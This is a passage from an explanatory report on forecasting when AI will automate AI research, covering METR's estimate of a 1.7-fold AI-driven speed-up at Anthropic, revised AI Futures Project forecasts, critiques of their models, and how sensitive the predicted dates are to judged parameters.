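AI Futures Project had made its previous forecast less than three months before the assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up progress this much until about five months later.

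The figure of 1.7 is consistent with a simple calculation:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + AI's share of the acceleration × (total acceleration − 1)

With METR's central figures, this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Other defensible inputs give much lower results.

| Total acceleration | AI's share | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (Anthropic's models) | 80% | 1.7x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 80% | 1.3x |
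| 1.4x | 50% | 1.2x |

The 50% share is close to the upper end of Tadepalli's estimate, which attributes more of the acceleration to extra compute for experiments. The lower rows would have surprised forecasters much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself). METR's figure did not surprise Mowshowitz. About six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so some of the evidence was already public.

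The model's August inputs help explain the low odds. Kokotajlo's figures imply a coding uplift of about 2.5x in November, which speeds up only part of the research. Cotra's calculation requires an uplift of about 10x for all research labour.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates is that the model underestimates how useful AI is for coding when it is close to the Automated Coder milestone. In the model, much of the benefit arrives only when the last few human tasks disappear. If so, the acceleration would start earlier than the model predicts.

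In the December 2025 revision, the developers made their dates later, largely because they expected less acceleration before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, assuming less acceleration made the model less accurate, although the 2025 data available at the time supported the change.

### New forecasts for 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. *AI 2027* puts that milestone in August 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on both forecasts.

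They used several methods, most of them much simpler than the full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
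| Davidson's simple model of a software-only intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The first row has two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters and the other does not. The two dates in the fourth row rest on different assumptions about when AI began to help. The date is December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until 12 months ago, because its help must then have grown faster.

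In the last method, the forecasters ran the existing model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In these runs, AI usually already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is why the date is so early. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because this excluded many runs that had reached 1.7 through faster growth than the two figures imply and so went on to progress faster.

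Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's structure is sound and only its parameters were wrong. Fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's settings reached a 1.7-fold speed-up, so the new dates come from the far tail of the original forecast. If the equations are wrong, the runs that pass the filter may have the right speed-up for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to later progress. The forecasters recognise that the model might need structural changes, but had not made them when they published.

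The straight-line extension of research taste is less exposed to this problem. It assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, without further acceleration from automation, and still gives 2027. But estimating how good AI's taste is today and how good it has to become involves judgement. The extension of staff reports gives the latest date. The forecasters suspect that staff exaggerate the uplift, which would make the date too early, and that growth will be faster than exponential, which would make it too late.

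Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures. Mowshowitz quotes his projection that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But most of these methods use data from Anthropic, and several use the same METR estimate, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if some of them used another developer's data.

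### Did Anthropic catch up with an older acceleration?

An earlier industry-wide analysis by Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change by helping researchers.

In a November 2026 post to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist used this history to question METR's explanation. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models were then the best in the industry. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company's progress therefore sped up once, at different times, rather than the industry's best models speeding up twice. The simplest explanation may be that both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement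 learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

This account would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes all developers. OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period, so adding its models raises the baseline pace.

A change in which company leads can look like an acceleration in other data too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's 10x. Anthropic's rising share of the total was enough to move the combined growth rate towards 10x, even if neither company grew faster than before.

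Like nostalgebraist, METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025, but they disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. METR based its answer largely on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see because Anthropic had redacted it. The public index scores cannot show which explanation is right, because both imply a trend about twice as steep as before.

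The next year of scores should be more informative. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its change in 2024, so if reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's should stay roughly straight too. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the trend should keep getting steeper. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would still be possible if the trend stayed straight, because the extrapolation of research taste requires only that the recent pace continue, but a return to the old pace would rule it out. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's scores showed no sign of it by October 2026.

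### Did one unusually strong model cause it?

Another possibility is that Anthropic made a single large gain with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models above its Opus models. A one-off gain raises every later score but leaves the growth rate unchanged, so an analyst who fits one straight line through the scores before and after it will overestimate that rate.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models' scores rule this out because they kept rising quickly after the jump.

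dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. If the faster growth began ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, it was 1.69 times as fast. Such a delay is likely because researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and their improvements then have to go into a new training run. If AI caused 80% of a 1.63-fold acceleration, its contribution would be a speedup of about 1.5 times instead of 1.7.

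METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which is evidence against the most obvious explanation for a jump, a larger training run. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have used as much compute as the long-run trend predicts, while the Opus models released around the same time used less. The jump would then look larger than it was because the other models were below trend.

The Opus scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They have risen by almost 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos models. The Opus models are smaller and cannot keep gaining on Mythos indefinitely. Some of their growth may come from distilling Mythos into Opus, which would help less as the gap closes.

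Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay also warns that the error bars are wide, so the apparent change could be partly noise. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times only recently, which would mean that it is still increasing.

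### Is the same thing happening at OpenAI?

Grendel1209 (2026) argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on 19 November that if AI were doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should show something similar, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI had published data on its own research, which showed that its researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July and that each contributor was changing about eight times as much code. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 concluded that readers should have less confidence in METR's result.

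If compute were the bottleneck, the number of experiments would probably stay flat. Progress could still speed up if AI improved research taste, so that researchers learned more from each experiment. But the data do show that an eightfold increase in code is weak evidence about the speed of research.

A few days later, other data from OpenAI seemed to support an acceleration. The company had published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A lower figure means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reported that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

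gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that ordinary events could explain most of this. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that its president, Greg Brockman, described as bringing together two years of research. The company could then quickly train larger models with compute that it already had. On this view, OpenAI made two years' worth of gains in about six months, without AI doing much of the research.

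If gw is right about the delay, the data would still show faster progress, but the acceleration would be much smaller. As a rough calculation, six months at the new rate lowers log-perplexity by 0.078, and the two years before that lowered it by 0.044. Averaged over the whole two and a half years, the decline is about 0.049 a year, which is a little over twice the old rate instead of seven times.

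Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, because it describes a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents Anthropic's own loss figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress that a graph of loss would not show.

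In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss improved sharply, but its models stayed on their previous trend on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, the MCI. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A model with a much better loss could therefore score no higher than the trend if it made poorer use of the extra text. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

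## How much do the results depend on guesses?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved all of its forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 because of METR's assessment of a single company. One piece of evidence can have such a large effect because data determine only some of a model's inputs. Others are rough estimates, and several of the most influential inputs are judgements.

| Kind of input | Example | Range or basis |
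|---|---|---|
| Measured | Number of AI chips sold | Mostly within a factor of about 1.5 |
| Measured | Time horizon of a released model | 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Loosely estimated | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2x to 50x a year |
| Loosely estimated | Current coding uplift | 1.04x to 4x |
| Judged | Time horizon that an Automated Coder needs | About a month to 125 years |
| Judged | How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | Arguments about the skills that long projects need |

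Even the measured inputs are becoming noisier. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the record time horizon was about five hours in January, and that she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR has few very long tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress.

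Coding uplift is harder to measure. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its latest productivity experiment unreliable, mainly because programmers who did not want to work without AI did not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had some doubts about the size of even these gains. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

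This uncertainty greatly affects the dates. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, uplift minus one doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20x. If uplift was 4x in August 2026, an Automated Coder arrives in September 2027. If it was 1.04x, the date is spring 2030.

Forecasters can move a predicted date without any new data by changing an input they set by judgment. In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because it lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

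### One parameter that can move the date by 21 years

Writing for METR, Kwa noted that the AI Futures Model's predicted arrival date for the Automated Coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending only on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is assumed to be than the last.

The effect is so large because it compounds. The next table extends the earlier example. In that example, AI starts with a 30-minute horizon, the first doubling takes 5.5 months, and an Automated Coder needs a 125-year horizon, which is 19 doublings away.

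| Each doubling takes | Time until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 2.3 years |
| 10% less | 4 years |
| The same time | 8.7 years |
| 5% more | 14 years |
| 10% more | 23 years |

These figures assume that effective compute grows steadily. In the model, compute growth slows over time, which makes the late dates even later. Lifland's median estimate was that each doubling gets 8% easier. When one of the developers set this value to 1%, the model's forecast for the Automated Coder was the start of 2040.

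The value describes doublings that have not happened yet, so past data cannot determine it. Lifland ruled out very fast acceleration because it fitted the historical record badly, but otherwise relied partly on personal experience of how much more planning and error correction long coding projects need.

The forecast also depends on the current rate of progress. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, assuming that every doubling of the horizon is equally hard moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Also assuming the faster recent trend, in which the horizon doubled about every four months, brought it back to 2030.

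### Why labour's share hardly matters in Kwa's model

Kwa's model omits this parameter, and its predicted dates vary less. The two inputs with the most effect are β (how much harder new ideas become to find) and 1/v (how much extra effective compute is needed for further automation).

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time AI takes to reach a given share of research tasks is proportional to 1/v. In the earlier worked example, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute grew 13x a year. At that pace, AI would reach 99% after 3 years if 1/v were 1.5, the low end of Kwa's range, and after 8.4 years if it were 4.2, the high end.

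The effect of β grows as algorithms improve. Algorithmic efficiency that grows 5x a year rises more than 15,000-fold in six years. Sustaining that pace requires research output to rise 18-fold if β is 0.3, but more than 15,000-fold if β is 1. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output rises only 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, so a high β slows progress.

Labour's share of research hardly affects the date because labour and compute both grow quickly in the model. Suppose that over six years the labour available for each remaining task rises 900-fold and compute rises 180-fold. With exponents that add up to 0.9, research output rises 127-fold if labour's share is 12% and 178-fold if it is 35%, a difference of only a factor of 1.4. Labour's share would matter more if companies stopped building data centres. With no growth in compute, output would rise 2-fold with a 12% share and 8.5-fold with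 a 35% share.

Kwa finds that slow automation would delay the median past 2036 only if 1/v were above 3.6, and that a β of 0.9 would still give a median of 2034. But these results depend on the ranges Kwa chose for the other parameters. David Rein, a colleague at METR, would set the lower end of the range for 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5. Kwa would like to test the model on past data, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for such a test to be informative.

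### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. That model forecast a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat harder to achieve than an Automated Coder. The simpler of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. It gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Titotal worked out the equation for this curve, which can be written as:

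H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T is the length of the first doubling, and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens. When t reaches T/α, the bracket becomes zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The model uses 4.5 months for T and 0.1 for α, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work would therefore become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

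Titotal had several other objections:

- The model used exact values for α and the starting horizon, with no uncertainty, even though α was one of its most influential parameters.
- When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI.
- In the second method, the developers described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
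- METR had only 11 data points, and very different curves fitted them. Titotal drew two that fitted almost equally well, one of which became infinite by 2030 while the other reached only a few months.

The developers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They traced the implausible results for 2022 to a bug that also made AI's help with research grow too quickly. Halfway to a superhuman coder, for example, AI in the model made research about 3.1 times as fast instead of the intended 1.9. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the developers' own, the fix moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

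But they defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. AI could reach that point with a finite amount of effective compute only if doublings of the horizon eventually became easier. They also expected skills such as planning and noticing mistakes to carry over from one long project to another.

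They replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon, as in the nanosecond example, should also make the first doubling take longer. A horizon of one minute is about four doublings below 15 minutes, so the first doubling should take 6.8 months instead of 4.5. The horizon then becomes infinite after 68 months instead of 45.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the curve still reaches infinity at a time that depends only on T and α. Data on recent progress can be used to estimate T but provide little information about α. The developers conceded that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped, and their next model used a range of values for α.

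A better way to choose between curves is to test how well each predicts data not used to fit it, as Epoch AI did in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, so progress may have sped up once rather than continuing to accelerate.

The AI Futures Model later added three to five years to the date. At Lifland's median settings, the date moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The developers broke down that change as follows.

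| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute limits research | 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in the 80% time horizon accounted for only about 0.6 years of this. The developers say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

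### What the models leave out

Forecasters correct for some omissions by hand. In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the AI Futures Model's median to be more than a year later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile, the date by which the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving, from 2062 to 2085.

The models treat inference compute crudely. In Kwa's model, people never have to wait for AI to finish its tasks. In the AI Futures Model, an AI counts as an Automated Coder only if it can replace a leading developer's programmers using 5% of the developer's compute. This limits the cost to that developer, but other companies might not be able to afford the same AI until later. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the hourly cost of running some AI models is already close to that of human labour.

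Leaving out hardware research probably makes the model's later stages too slow. Mainly for this reason, Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from the model's 43% to 60%. Halstead instead limits how long the transition to TED-AI (AI that matches top experts at almost everything) can take. Each simulation uses a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal probability. Both adjustments are guesses about a process that the model does not simulate.

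Forecasts based on benchmarks could be too early because benchmark tasks differ from real work. Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but that most of this code was of low value. A forecaster who treats the share of code as a share of useful work would greatly overestimate AI's contribution. Sarma and colleagues add that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years, and that some test questions have ended up in training data. Nobody knows how much AI with a given METR time horizon would speed up research.

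None of the main models predicts whether companies or governments will deliberately slow AI down. The AI Futures Project did not state until August 2026 that its forecasts assume no such slowdown. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between older and newer dates may therefore come from a change in whether the forecasts account for slowdowns.

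The forecasters also hope that their assumption will prove wrong. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the predicted date could pass without the milestone, but this would not show that the model was wrong.

### Are detailed models worth building?

Titotal argues that people should not base important decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or has matched real data. Elaborate simulations can make guesses look like rigorous research. For example, the developers published a graph of time horizons alongside *AI 2027*, and many readers took the graph for the model's output. Lifland later confirmed that it was only a rough illustration.

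The developers reply that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. People have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, whether or not they estimate a date. Law school, for instance, costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades, so it is a worse choice if AI will soon do most legal work. Titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty, but a specialist in AI policy pointed out in response that such plans can be hard to find. Someone might go straight into state politics if they expect AGI within a few years, but spend a decade building expertise first if they expect it in 30.

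The dispute supports the case for publishing explicit models. Titotal could find a nine-month error because the code was public, and nobody can check an expert's intuition that way. Explicit assumptions also show where forecasters disagree and what they should measure next. The AI Futures Project started looking for alternatives to time horizons partly because people disagreed strongly about whether doublings get easier.

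It is less clear whether modelling causes makes forecasts more accurate. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared ways of predicting the costs of 62 technologies. Cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than the passage of time, because production usually grew exponentially. Modelling the causes of AI progress likewise adds little as long as the inputs keep growing steadily. It helps more if compute growth slows or AI takes over research, but forecasters have the least data about those conditions.

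The criticism of false precision applies most clearly to the probabilities. In August 2026, the AI Futures Model with Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Three months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic was unexpected under the model with every forecaster's settings. As in Kwa's model, the simulations vary the parameters but not the equations.

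Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as scenarios to prepare for instead of planning around a single date. They suggest that planners agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. They also want independent organisations to challenge the assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with what happens.

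### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues think this consistency strengthens the evidence, although they note that all the methods have serious limitations. The methods are also less independent than they look, because survey respondents and market traders can read the compute-based forecasts, and developers of mechanistic models borrow parameter values from one another.

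Suppose ten models share inputs that typically make their dates wrong by three years, and each model also has its own error of about one year. Their dates will be close together because the shared error moves them all in the same direction. Averaging the ten dates reduces the typical error only from 3.2 years to 3.0. If the models' errors were completely independent, averaging would reduce it to 1.0.

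Most models take their figures for growth in algorithmic efficiency from the same few studies, so any error in those studies will carry over to all the models that use them.
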